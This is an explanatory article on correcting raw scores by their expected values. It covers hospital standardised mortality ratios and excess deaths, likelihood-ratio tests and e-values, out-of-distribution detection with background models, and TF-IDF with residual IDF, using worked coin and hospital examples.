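# Correcting a score by its expected value: likelihood ratios, TF-IDF, observed-to-expected ratios and out-of-distribution detection

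## What does it mean to correct a score by its expected value?

Correcting a score by its expected value separates what is special about an item from what is ordinary for items of its kind. A large hospital records more deaths than a small one, a common word appears in more documents than a rare one, and a plain photograph is easier to predict than a crowded one, so comparing their raw numbers can be misleading. To correct a score, an analyst works out the number that an ordinary item of the same kind would produce, then subtracts it from the measured score or divides the score by it. Epidemiologists correct death counts this way, search engine designers correct word counts and similarities, and machine-learning researchers correct the probabilities that a model assigns to its inputs.

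A hospital has 120 deaths in a year, while national death rates predict 100 for the patients it treated. The raw, or uncorrected, score is 120. The country's patients form the reference distribution, which is the population, collection or model that represents ordinary cases. The expected score is 100, the number of deaths the hospital would have if its patients came from the reference distribution. Epidemiologists write O for the observed count and E for the expected one. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) explains that an analyst calculates E by giving each patient a predicted risk of death and adding up the risks. If 2,000 patients each had a risk of 1 per cent and another 800 each had a risk of 10 per cent, E would be 20 + 80 = 100.

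### Four ways to compare 120 with 100

The difference correction subtracts the expected score from the raw score, which here gives 20. The result has the same unit as the raw score, so it measures the absolute size of the gap. During the COVID-19 pandemic, statisticians reported this difference as excess deaths. Our World in Data's *Excess mortality during the Coronavirus pandemic (COVID-19)* gives roughly 480,000 excess deaths in the United States in 2020, compared with 350,000 confirmed COVID-19 deaths. England's Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID) uses the same subtraction and reports a negative number when fewer people die than expected.

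The 20 deaths are not 20 identifiable people. In *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026), NHS England compares observed with expected deaths for each hospital trust, a body that runs one or more public hospitals. It calls the expected number "a statistical construct" and warns against reading the difference as a count of avoidable or excess deaths. Case reviews support the warning. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, reviewers judged 3.6 per cent of the deaths they examined at 34 English trusts to be avoidable, and that share varied little with a trust's mortality ratio. An increase in the ratio from 1.05 to 1.15 was associated with a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the share of avoidable deaths, and the confidence interval, from −0.2 to 0.7, includes zero.

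The ratio correction divides the raw score by the expected score, which here gives 1.2. When O counts deaths and E comes from a standard population's age-specific death rates, epidemiologists call the result the standardised mortality ratio, or SMR. Units and scale cancel, so 12 deaths against an expected 10 gives the same ratio as 1,200 against 1,000. Subtracting one gives the percentage excess, here 20 per cent. Our World in Data prefers this percentage for comparing countries with different populations. *Impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on excess deaths*, a study of the Brazilian state of Pernambuco, also presents the percentage instead of the plain difference, because places differ in population and in the number of deaths they would normally have. It gives the ratio of observed to expected deaths for each of the state's regional health departments too.

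The logarithm of the ratio is ln(1.2) = 0.18. It measures the same relative gap as the ratio, but a rise and the fall that reverses it have the same size. Going from 100 to 120 is a rise of 20 per cent and going back is a fall of 16.7 per cent, while the log ratios are +0.18 and −0.18. Log ratios also add. A rise from 100 to 120 and then to 150 gives 0.182 + 0.223 = 0.405, which is ln(1.5), whereas the percentage rises, 20 and 25, do not sum to 50. *How Should Relative Changes Be Measured?* (Törnqvist, Vartia and Vartia, 1985) showed that no other measure of relative change is at once symmetric, additive and "normed", meaning that it agrees with the ordinary percentage for small changes. The two differ for large changes. *Mean relative error and standard relative deviation* (Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a doubling, which is a rise of 100 per cent, has a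 log ratio of 0.69. The same paper shows that the log ratio equals the difference divided by a particular average of the two numbers, the logarithmic mean. For 100 and 120 this mean is about 109.7, and 20/109.7 = 0.18.

None of these three numbers measures how easily chance could have produced the gap. To measure that, an analyst divides the difference by the standard deviation that the count would have in an ordinary hospital. Analysts commonly assume that deaths follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events and has a variance equal to its mean. E alone therefore determines the whole distribution, as Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) note in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*. With E = 100, the standard deviation is √100 = 10 and the standardised difference is 20/10 = 2. An ordinary hospital with this E would have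 120 deaths or more in about 3 per cent of years. Official statisticians have also used a version on the log scale. HSCIC's *Indicator Specification* (2015), an earlier rulebook for the English indicator, takes the standard error of ln(O/E) to be 1/√E, so the standardised value is √E × ln(O/E), or 1.82. The log scale shortens upward departures and lengthens downward ones, so 80 deaths would score −2.23 instead of −2.

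### When the correction changes a ranking

Subtracting the same constant from every score, or dividing every score by the same positive constant, doesn't change the order of the items. If one hospital has more deaths than another, it still has more after an analyst subtracts 50 from both counts or halves both. The correction can reorder items only if the expected score depends on something that varies between them, such as a hospital's mix of patients, a sentence's length, a word's frequency or an image's complexity.

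Consider three invented hospitals.

| Hospital | O | E | O − E | O/E | ln(O/E) | (O − E)/√E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 300 | 320 | −20 | 0.94 | −0.06 | −1.1 |
| Medium | 120 | 100 | 20 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| Small | 40 | 32 | 8 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 1.4 |

By raw deaths the order is Large, Medium, Small. Subtracting the three hospitals' average count, about 153, from each leaves that order unchanged. Subtracting each hospital's own E moves Large from first place to last. Dividing by E instead reverses the raw order, putting Small first. The standardised difference puts Medium first again, because eight deaths above an expectation of 32 are weaker evidence than 20 above 100. For real hospitals, NHS England's *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* calls ranking trusts by their ratios inappropriate. Each ratio compares a trust with the England average for patients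 like its own, not with another trust.

A coarse expected value can fail in much the same way as a constant. Pavlou and colleagues write that, without risk adjustment, E is the number of patients times the overall death rate. In the year to March 2026, England recorded about 282,000 deaths among 9.3 million hospital discharges, or 3 per cent. At that rate, the hospital with 2,800 patients would have an E of about 85 and a ratio of 1.41, and much of the apparent excess would come from its 800 high-risk patients. Because the unadjusted E varies only with the number of patients, it corrects for a hospital's size but still penalises hospitals for treating very ill patients.

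Another example is TF-IDF, a score used in search engines that multiplies a word's count in a document by the logarithm of the inverse share of documents that contain the word. For a one-word query, every document's count gets the same multiplier, so the ranking is the same as by raw count. For a query with one rare word and one common word, the rare word gets a larger multiplier, so a document that uses the rare word once can rank above one that repeats the common word.

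Researchers often judge a score only by how it ranks cases, usually with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose inspectors found poor care at Medium and Small but not at Large. Raw deaths rank both below Large, which gives an AUROC of 0. Subtracting 153 from every count leaves it at 0, but subtracting each hospital's own E raises it to 1. The three hospitals were chosen for illustration and aren't evidence about real ones, but shifting every score by the same constant never improves an AUROC, because the ranking stays the same.

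A constant can matter in one way, when a later step discards the sign. If an analyst ranks items by their distance from the average in either direction, using a different value for the average can reorder them.

### Two meanings of "expected score"

In the hospital case, the expected score is the average number of deaths across many imaginary hospitals that treat the same patients at the reference death rates. Other fields subtract something that looks similar, but the operation is different and is based on likelihoods. The likelihood of some data under a model is the probability that the model assigns to them. For example, a model of a fair coin assigns the sequence heads, heads, tails a likelihood of ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum, here 3 × ln(½) ≈ −2.08. Each further toss adds another negative term, so long sequences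 have lower log-likelihoods than short ones even when nothing about them is unusual. The log-likelihood is therefore a raw score that needs correction.

An analyst could correct a log-likelihood score by subtracting the average log-likelihood of a set of reference data. An average over all the reference data is the same for every item, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking. The average has to vary between items, for example by including only reference items of the same length as the one being scored. Alternatively, the analyst could score the same item with a second model, fitted to the reference data, and subtract that log-likelihood. The result is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the item under the first model divided by its probability under the second. For choosing between two fully specified models, no other test has a higher detection rate than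 the likelihood-ratio test at the same false-alarm rate.

In epidemiology, the expected count E is an average under reference rates. Embedding search represents texts as lists of numbers, compares them by similarity, and can subtract an item's average similarity to a reference set. TF-IDF also starts from an average over the collection, the share of documents that contain a word, but it multiplies by the logarithm of that share's inverse rather than subtracting.

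The second model appears mostly in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which identifies inputs drawn from a different source than a model's training data. Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat an input as having a background part, common to the whole population, and a semantic part, specific to the training data. They train one model on the training data and a second, the background model, on copies of the data randomly perturbed to destroy the meaningful patterns. If both models capture the background equally well, its contribution cancels in the ratio of their likelihoods. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a user must still find out what the background statistics are and fit a model to them. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) avoids training a second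 model by correcting for an estimate of the input's complexity.

The rule about constants also applies to the background model. *Resultant* (2024) derives that a background model widens the gap between the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs by its average log-likelihood on unfamiliar inputs minus its average on familiar ones. Suppose the first model gives familiar inputs −1,000 on average and unfamiliar ones −900, so the unfamiliar ones wrongly look more probable. Subtracting the scores of a background model that averages −1,100 on familiar inputs and −850 on unfamiliar ones gives +100 and −50, which is the right order and moves the gap by 250. If the background model averages −950 on both groups, the corrected averages are −50 and +50, and the unfamiliar inputs stay 100 ahead. The method does not ensure that the background model will correct the order.

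### What the corrections guarantee

E is by definition the mean of O under the reference distribution. Under that distribution, O − E therefore averages zero and O/E averages one for hospitals of every size, which makes zero and one natural neutral points. The log ratio averages slightly below zero, at about −1/(2E) if O is Poisson, which is −0.005 when E is 100.

For likelihoods, the guarantee holds for the ratio but not for its logarithm. Suppose the first model, p, is a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and the reference model, q, is a fair coin. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for heads and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for tails, which average exactly one over tosses of the fair coin. This holds for any pair of models if q gives some probability to everything that p allows, because multiplying p/q by q gives p, and the probabilities in p sum to one. The natural logarithms of the two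 ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22. An ordinary item therefore tends to score below zero on a log-likelihood ratio, and a score of zero means that both models give the item the same probability.

All this assumes that E is correct. Our World in Data used to take the average deaths of 2015–2019 as its baseline. It switched to a regression that follows trends because a growing and ageing population has more deaths each year even without a crisis, so the old average would show excess deaths in a normal year.

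Even with the right E, corrected scores for small and large hospitals have the same average but different spreads. Under the Poisson assumption, O − E has a standard deviation of √E, which grows with hospital size, and O/E has a standard deviation of 1/√E, which shrinks with it. A ratio of 1.2 is one standard deviation above neutral when E is 25 and ten above when E is 2,500. Flagging every hospital with a ratio above 1.2 will therefore mostly flag small ones, while flagging every difference above 20 will mostly flag large ones.

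Dividing by √E evens out the spread only if chance is the sole source of variation, which it seldom is in practice. Imperfect risk adjustment and poor data add further variation, called overdispersion, and Pavlou and colleagues warn that ignoring it flags too many hospitals. One remedy is to add a between-hospital variance to 1/E on the log scale. If ordinary hospitals truly differ from one another by a standard deviation of 0.1 in ln(O/E), the variance for the hospital with 120 deaths doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, and its standardised value falls from 1.82 to 1.29. The hospital is no longer close to being flagged, although its O and E haven't changed. When Pavlou and colleagues compared approaches on real data for 41 cardiac surgery hospitals, the approaches flagged three hospitals in total and agreed on only one.

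A false-alarm rate calculated from the Poisson distribution can be badly wrong. Termorshuizen and colleagues compared 877 SMRs from the Dutch intensive care registry, each for one unit in one calendar year, with limits that should contain about 95 per cent of ordinary results. Chance alone would have put around 44 outside the limits, but 206 fell outside. The scores cannot distinguish units with better or worse care from units whose patients' risk the model misjudged. Wider limits flag fewer results but miss real differences. Even among the results inside the narrow limits, the odds of dying for patients with the same predicted risk differed between units, by a factor of 1.13 for the median pair.

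## Why does the theory start from the likelihood ratio?

A rule for flagging unusual items can raise a false alarm by flagging an ordinary item, or miss an item that really is different. An analyst can make false alarms as rare as desired by flagging almost nothing. It is harder to find, among all the rules with the same false-alarm rate, the one that misses least. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, showed that in the simplest case this rule flags the items whose likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold.

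We need a second model because a low probability under the reference distribution is not enough reason to flag an outcome. Ten flips of a fair coin can produce 1,024 sequences, each with probability 1/1,024, including ten heads. Ten heads looks suspicious only because some other hypothesis, such as a coin biased towards heads, makes it much more probable. This was not obvious in the 1920s. Bartlett recalls in *Neyman and the Theory of Statistical Inference* that R. A. Fisher, the leading statistician of the time, tended to discuss tests with the reference hypothesis alone. Pearson credited the idea of considering alternatives to a letter of May 1926 from William Gosset, the inventor of the t-test.

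### Why the ratio misses least

The result needs two fully specified hypotheses, meaning that each gives a probability to every possible outcome. As before, q is the reference model and p is the alternative. The likelihood-ratio rule flags an outcome if p/q is at least some number c.

The ratio rule detects at least as many of the items that come from p as any other rule with the same false-alarm rate. Outcomes that both rules flag help both equally, so the comparison depends only on the outcomes that one rule flags and the other doesn't. Because the false-alarm rates are equal, the outcomes that only the ratio rule flags have the same total probability under q, r, as those that only the other rule flags. Wherever the ratio rule flags, p is at least c times q, so the outcomes that it alone flags have a total probability under p of at least c × r. Wherever it doesn't flag, p is less than c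 times q, so the outcomes that only the other rule flags have a total probability under p of at most c × r.

A test has a limit on its false alarm rate. Each outcome it flags adds that outcome's probability under q to the false alarm rate and its probability under p to the detection rate. Flagging the outcomes with the highest ratio of p to q first therefore gives the highest possible detection rate for the false alarm rate it produces.

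Neyman and Pearson also calculated how much a poorer choice of statistic raises the miss rate. Suppose we have five measurements from a normal distribution with a known mean, and want to test whether its standard deviation is larger than a reference value. The likelihood ratio depends on the average squared distance from the known mean. Neyman and Pearson thought analysts had probably often used the sample variance instead, which measures distances from the average of the five measurements. If the true standard deviation is twice the reference value and the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, the likelihood-ratio test misses the difference 42 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a test based on the sample variance.

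### Eight heads in ten flips

Let q be a fair coin and p a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each tail multiplies it by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A sequence of eight heads and two tails gives 1.5⁸ × 0.5² = 6.41, so it is about six times as probable under the biased coin as under the fair one. Its log-likelihood is −5.07 under the biased coin and −6.93 under the fair one, and the difference is 1.86, which is ln(6.41).

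| Heads in 10 flips | Likelihood ratio | Probability, fair coin | Probability, biased coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.7 | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| 9 | 19.2 | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| 8 | 6.41 | 4.4% | 28.2% |
| 7 | 2.14 | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| 6 | 0.71 | 20.5% | 14.6% |

Flagging eight or more heads gives a false-alarm rate of 5.5 per cent and detects the biased coin 52.6 per cent of the time. Flagging any sequence that starts with four heads gives a slightly higher false-alarm rate, 6.25 per cent, but detects the biased coin only 31.6 per cent of the time. In this example, counting sequences is enough to prove that no rule with the same false-alarm rate as the first detects the biased coin more often. The first rule flags 56 of the 1,024 sequences, so any rule with the same false-alarm rate must also flag 56. Under the biased coin, each sequence the first rule flags has a probability of at least 0.63 per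 cent, and each sequence it leaves out has a probability of at most 0.21 per cent. Replacing any flagged sequence with an unflagged one therefore lowers the detection rate.

With so few outcomes, only some false-alarm rates are possible without randomizing. To reach exactly 5 per cent, an analyst would always flag nine or ten heads and would flag eight heads at random with probability 89 per cent. This rule detects the biased coin 49.6 per cent of the time.

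In the earlier coin example, the ratio averages one under the fair coin, but its distribution is lopsided. A fair coin produces six heads or fewer 83 per cent of the time, and the ratio is then below one. Rare large values, such as 57.7, bring the average up to one.

The logarithm shows the typical behaviour better. Its expected value per flip is ½ × 0.405 − ½ × 0.693 = −0.144 under the fair coin and 0.75 × 0.405 − 0.25 × 0.693 = +0.131 under the biased one. The second number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, which is the average of ln(p/q) over data from p. The first is minus the divergence of q from p. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the measure for telling two populations apart, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.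 Its value generally differs between the two directions, as 0.144 and 0.131 do here.

These averages determine how quickly evidence builds up. After ten flips the log ratio averages −1.4 for a fair coin and +1.3 for a biased one, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.5, so the two distributions overlap heavily. After 100 flips the averages are −14.4 and +13.1, while the standard deviations grow only to 5.5 and 4.8.

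### Counting as a coarse likelihood ratio

An observed-to-expected ratio estimates the same quantity without a formula for p. To compute it, we divide the possible outcomes into cells and count how many of N items fall into each. The expected count E in a cell is N times the cell's probability under the reference distribution. The observed count O is, apart from chance, N times the cell's probability under the distribution that produced the data. N cancels, so O/E estimates the ratio of the two probabilities. If the cell is so small that neither density changes much inside it, O/E also estimates the ratio of the densities there, which is the likelihood ratio for an item in that cell.

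Suppose we flip the biased coin in 1,024 batches of ten. On average, 288 batches have exactly eight heads, compared with 45 for a fair coin. The ratio 288/45 is 6.4, the same as the likelihood ratio for eight heads. If we instead count batches with eight or more heads, the averages are 538 for the biased coin and 56 for the fair coin, and the ratio is 9.6. This is the average of the likelihood ratios for eight, nine and ten heads (6.4, 19.2 and 57.7), weighted by how often a fair coin produces each result. If we used 9.6 as the score for all these batches, it would be too high for a batch with exactly eight heads and too low for a batch with ten.

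Particle physicists use histograms to estimate the likelihood ratio when they can simulate a theory but can't write down its probabilities. *A Guide to Constraining Effective Field Theories with Machine Learning* (2018) simulates collisions under two hypotheses, sorts them into histogram bins and takes the ratio of the bin contents as the likelihood ratio. It uses 80 bins for the momentum of a particle jet and 20 for the angle between two jets. Using more bins makes each one narrower but leaves fewer events in it. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) faces the same trade-off and sets the ratio to one, the neutral value, in bins with too few points.

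### When a hypothesis has unknown parts

A hospital's patients may die more often than the reference rates predict, but nobody knows in advance by how much. Neyman and Pearson called a hypothesis composite if it leaves a parameter unspecified. In 1928, at Pearson's suggestion, they had already proposed a generalised likelihood ratio for this case. It compares the best-fitting model among all those allowed with the best-fitting model under the reference hypothesis. For eight heads in ten flips, the best-fitting coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and its likelihood ratio against the fair coin is 1.6⁸ × 0.4² = 6.87.

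This number is not comparable with 6.41, because the analyst chose the alternative after seeing the data. The ratio is therefore never below one, and under a fair coin it averages 4.66 for ten flips, so it needs its own threshold. *The Large-Sample Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio for Testing Composite Hypotheses* (Wilks, 1938) supplies an approximate one. If the reference hypothesis is true and the sample is large, twice the logarithm of the generalised ratio approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables. The number of terms in the sum, called its degrees of freedom, is d − m, where d is the number of free parameters in the larger model and m is the number left free by the reference hypothesis (MIT, *Wilks's Theorem; A Likelihood Ratio Test for Nested Composite Hypotheses*, 2015).

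For the hospital with 120 deaths against an expected 100, the best-fitting death rate is O/E = 1.2 times the reference rate. Under the Poisson assumption, the log of the generalised ratio is O ln(O/E) − (O − E) = 1.88. Twice that is 3.76, just below the 5 per cent cut-off of 3.84 for one degree of freedom. For a hospital with 12 deaths against an expected 10, O/E is the same but twice the log is 0.38, because the likelihood ratio for the whole count also depends on the amount of data.

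Wilks's approximation can be poor in small samples. For eight heads in ten tosses, twice the log ratio is 3.855, just above the cut-off for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. But a fair coin gives eight or more of either side 10.9 per cent of the time. According to Hogg's *On the Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio* (1956), the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size.

The cut-off also depends on the question. Chernoff (1954), in *On the Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio*, considered tests of which side of a boundary a parameter lies on. If the true value is on the boundary, the statistic is zero half of the time and follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom the other half. An analyst who asks only whether mortality is too high therefore uses a 5 per cent cut-off of 2.71 instead of 3.84, and the statistic for the hospital with 120 deaths exceeds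 2.71.

### A bound that needs only the average

Neyman and Pearson presented their tests as rules of behaviour that limit how often a user is wrong in the long run. They doubted that a test could show whether a particular hypothesis was true. More recent work treats the score itself as a measure of evidence. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a non-negative score whose average under the reference hypothesis is at most one. Dividing any non-negative score by its mean under the reference gives an e-value. O/E is therefore an e-value, and so is the likelihood ratio.

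Under the reference, an e-value reaches c or more with probability at most 1/c. For example, if more than a tenth of ordinary cases scored 10 or higher, those cases alone would bring the average above one. This is Markov's inequality, which requires knowing only the distribution's mean and therefore gives a weak bound. The table compares this bound with the exact Poisson probability for hospitals with 100 expected deaths. The likelihood ratio uses one alternative, fixed in advance, in which patients die at 1.2 times the reference rate.

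| Observed deaths | O/E | Bound from O/E | Likelihood ratio | Bound from likelihood ratio | Exact Poisson probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1.2 | 83% | 6.5 | 15% | 2.8% |
| 130 | 1.3 | 77% | 41 | 2.5% | 0.23% |
| 150 | 1.5 | 67% | 1,553 | 0.06% | 0.0002% |

The bound from O/E is useless for deciding which hospital to inspect. The bound from the likelihood ratio is much tighter, though still five times the exact probability at 120 deaths and about 300 times at 150. The exact probability and the likelihood-ratio bound both assume a Poisson distribution, so overdispersion can make both too small. The bound from O/E holds for any spread, as long as E is right.

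Someone who only wants a yes-or-no decision on a fixed data set therefore has little reason to apply Markov's inequality to a likelihood ratio. In the coin example, the bound falls to 5.5 per cent only when the ratio is at least 18.3, which requires at least nine heads. That rule detects the biased coin 24 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the Neyman–Pearson rule.

E-values are more useful when data arrive in stages. If one experiment gives an e-value of 3 and a later, independent one gives 4, their product, 12, is also an e-value. Ramdas and Wang give the example of a scientist who receives a record of eight flips, seven of them heads, including the last five, but isn't told how the stopping point was chosen. If the plan was to flip eight times, the probability of a result this extreme under a fair coin is 0.035. If the plan was to stop after five heads in a row, it is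 0.078. Under either plan, the likelihood ratio of the 75 per cent coin to the fair coin is 8.5, and Markov's bound applies to it.

### Why the likelihood ratio grows fastest

Multiplication also determines which e-value is best. Ramdas and Wang describe an e-value as a bet against the reference hypothesis: a sceptic pays one dollar and gets back the e-value in dollars. If the sceptic reinvests everything in each round, the e-values multiply, and the money's long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of the e-value.

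For a single reference model q, any e-value that averages exactly one under q has the form s/q, where s is a probability distribution, so choosing an e-value amounts to choosing s. If the data come from p, the e-value's growth rate is the average of ln(s/q), which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q minus that of p from s. The second divergence is never negative and is zero only if s = p, so the likelihood ratio p/q has the highest growth rate, equal to the divergence of p from q.

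Betting as if the 75 per cent coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time gives a growth rate of 0.131 per flip, which typically turns one dollar into about 480,000 dollars after 100 flips. Betting as if it were a 60 per cent coin gives a growth rate of 0.081 and about 3,300 dollars, and betting as if it were a 90 per cent coin gives 0.038 and about 47 dollars. Betting everything on heads gives the highest average return on a single flip, 1.5 compared with 1.25 for the likelihood ratio, but the sceptic loses everything on the first tail. An e-value built from the Neyman–Pearson rule has the same problem, because it is 18.3 for eight or more heads and zero otherwise.

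A composite reference hypothesis makes the problem harder because the score must average at most one under every model in the hypothesis. *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2025) proves that a best e-value always exists for any set of reference models and any single alternative. The paper calls it the numeraire, a finance term for the asset against which all others are measured. Any other e-value divided by the numeraire averages at most one under the alternative, so none has a higher expected log growth. If the reference is a single model that allows everything the alternative allows, the numeraire is the ordinary likelihood ratio.

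Suppose the reference hypothesis is "heads comes up at most half the time" and the alternative is still the 75 per cent coin. If the true probability of heads is θ, the likelihood ratio against the fair coin averages 1.5θ + 0.5(1 − θ) = 0.5 + θ per flip. This is at most one for every θ up to one half, so the ratio is an e-value for the whole set. A lemma by Larsson and colleagues states that the numeraire for a smaller set is also the numeraire for a larger one if it is still an e-value there. The likelihood ratio against the fair coin, the member of the set that is hardest to tell from the alternative, is therefore the numeraire for the whole set.

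A composite alternative has no comparably general solution. One approach is to maximise the growth rate in the worst case. If the alternatives are all coins that land heads at least 75 per cent of the time, the worst case is the 75 per cent coin, and the same likelihood ratio is still the best choice. *Optimal e-variables under constraints* (2026) proves a general version of this reduction for problems that have such a least favourable pair of models. If the alternatives include every coin biased towards heads, however slightly, the worst case is almost a fair coin, and the best worst-case strategy is not to bet. *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable* (2026) finds the same kind of trivial solution in two other problems. It gets useful e-values by instead judging growth relative to the best possible against each alternative.

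### The ratio depends on the alternative

The likelihood ratio is the best score only against the alternative that the analyst specified. Neyman and Pearson noted that the best rule for detecting one alternative is in general not the best for detecting another. Sometimes a single rule is best for many alternatives. For ten coin flips, the likelihood ratio rises with the number of heads for any bias towards heads, so flagging eight or more heads is the best rule at its false-alarm rate against every such coin. If the coin instead lands tails 75 per cent of the time, this rule flags it in only 0.04 per cent of cases.

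The value of the ratio is more sensitive to the choice of alternative than the ranking is. Suppose that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time but the analyst uses the 75 per cent alternative. The log ratio then falls by an average of 0.034 per flip, and after 100 flips the ratio is typically about 1/30. This favours the fair coin, even though the coin is biased, because 60 per cent is closer to 50 than to 75. Ramdas and Wang give a similar case for a single measurement with a standard deviation of one. A reading of 2 is fairly unusual if the true mean is zero, since the chance of a reading that high is 0.023. Yet the likelihood ratio is only 0.08 against the alternative that the mean is 5, which favours zero, while it would be 7.4 against a mean of 2.

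A likelihood ratio can miss a pattern completely if the alternative is of the wrong kind. This matters for out-of-distribution detection, where the source of the unfamiliar inputs is usually unknown. For five heads followed by five tails, the likelihood ratio of the 75 per cent coin to the fair coin is 0.24, the same as for any other ten-flip sequence with five heads. If the alternative is instead a sticky coin, whose first flip is fair and whose later flips each repeat the previous result 75 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1.5⁸ × 0.5 = 12.8, because the sequence has eight repeats and one change.

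## How does TF-IDF compare a document with its collection?

A likelihood ratio needs two models, but the TF-IDF formula includes only one explicitly, which is the collection of all the documents that a search engine covers. If a word occurs O times in a document, and b of the collection's d documents contain it, its TF-IDF score is O × ln(d/b). The factor ln(d/b), called the inverse document frequency (IDF), is zero for a word that every document contains and about 6.9 for a word that one document in 1,000 contains.

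The IDF factor came first, in Spärck Jones's (1972) *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, which argued for measuring a word's specificity by how many documents it applies to instead of by what it means. In one test collection of 200 documents, the word stem "flow-" occurred in 144, so a match on it did little to distinguish documents. But across three collections of 200, 541 and 797 documents, deleting such common words from search requests lowered the highest achievable recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds, by at least 30 per cent. Users relied on these words, and "flow-" alone appeared in 12 of the 42 requests for its collection.

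Spärck Jones therefore kept the common words and gave them less weight. The original weight was a whole number that fell by one each time the number of documents containing the word roughly doubled. In the 200-document collection, a word in 90 documents had weight 2 and a word in three documents had weight 7. A document that matched a request on two words found in 15 and 43 documents scored 8, while one that matched on words found in three and seven documents scored 13. The weights improved results on all three collections as much as any other method had, including carefully built thesauri.

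This weight ignored how often a word occurs within a document. Sheridan, Ahmed and Farooque (2025), in *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme*, credit Salton and Yang (1973), in *On the Specification of Term Values in Automatic Indexing*, with multiplying the count by IDF. Neither IDF nor the product involved an expected count. The collection still works as a reference distribution, because b/d estimates the probability that a random document from it contains the word, and IDF is minus the logarithm of that probability.

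### Ten occurrences where chance predicts one

Suppose a word occurs 10 times in a document of 1,000 words and makes up one in every 1,000 words of the collection. At the collection's rate, the document would contain the word once on average, so O = 10 and E = 1. The difference correction gives 9 and the ratio correction gives 10.

A log-likelihood ratio compares the word's rate in the document, 0.01, with its rate in the collection, 0.001. Each occurrence is ten times as probable at the document's rate, so the ten occurrences contribute 10 × ln(10) = 23.0, which is O ln(O/E). The other 990 words are slightly less probable at the document's rate and contribute 990 × ln(0.99/0.999) = −9.0. The whole log ratio is 14.1.

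A common variant, TF-ICF, where ICF is inverse collection frequency, replaces the share of documents that contain the word with the word's share of all the words in the collection. In the example, TF-ICF is 10 × ln(1,000) = 69.1, three times as large as O ln(O/E). O ln(O/E) also includes the log-likelihood of the ten occurrences at the document's own rate of one in 100, which is 10 × ln(0.01) = −46.1. Adding this to 69.1 gives 23.0.

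TF-ICF is therefore minus the log-likelihood of the occurrences under the reference model. This is only one part of a log-likelihood ratio, which also needs an alternative model. As with the ten heads from a fair coin, a low probability under the reference doesn't by itself make an outcome remarkable. If the word occurs 10 times in a document of 10,000 words, E is also 10 and the word is exactly as frequent as usual. TF-ICF is still 69.1, but the own-rate term is now −69.1, so the two cancel.

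### How many documents contain the word

TF-IDF can differ greatly from TF-ICF, because IDF also depends on how the word is spread among documents. Suppose every document in the collection has 1,000 words. If the word is scattered at random, its count per document follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and 63 per cent of documents contain it. IDF is then 0.46, and the document with ten occurrences has a TF-IDF of 4.6. If the word instead appears ten times in some documents and never in the others, only 10 per cent of documents contain it, so IDF is 2.30 and TF-IDF is 23.0. O, E and TF-ICF are the same in both cases.

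Let m be the word's average count in the documents that contain it. Its average count over all documents is then m × b/d, which equals E for a document of average length. So d/b = m/E, and TF-IDF equals O ln(m/E). This is O ln(O/E) with m in place of the O inside the logarithm. If the word appears ten times in every document that contains it, m and O are both 10 and the two formulas agree.

Linguists call the tendency of words to bunch up in a few documents burstiness. Church and Gale (1995), in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, measured it in 85,432 Associated Press stories from 1989. "Boycott" and "somewhat" each occurred about 1,000 times. If they had been scattered at random, each would have appeared in about 1,000 stories. "Somewhat" appeared in 979, but "boycott" appeared in only 676. A story that mentions a boycott is likely to be about one and to use the word again, whereas a story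 on any topic can include "somewhat".

Church and Gale define residual IDF as a word's observed IDF minus the IDF that a Poisson model predicts from the word's total count. This difference equals the log of the expected number of documents containing the word divided by the observed number. The model predicts that "boycott" will appear in 1,003 stories, but it appears in 676, so its residual IDF is log₂(1,003/676) = 0.57. The residual IDF of "somewhat" is 0.04. Residual IDF therefore corrects the number of documents by its expected value, with the sign reversed so that words bunched in fewer documents than expected score high.

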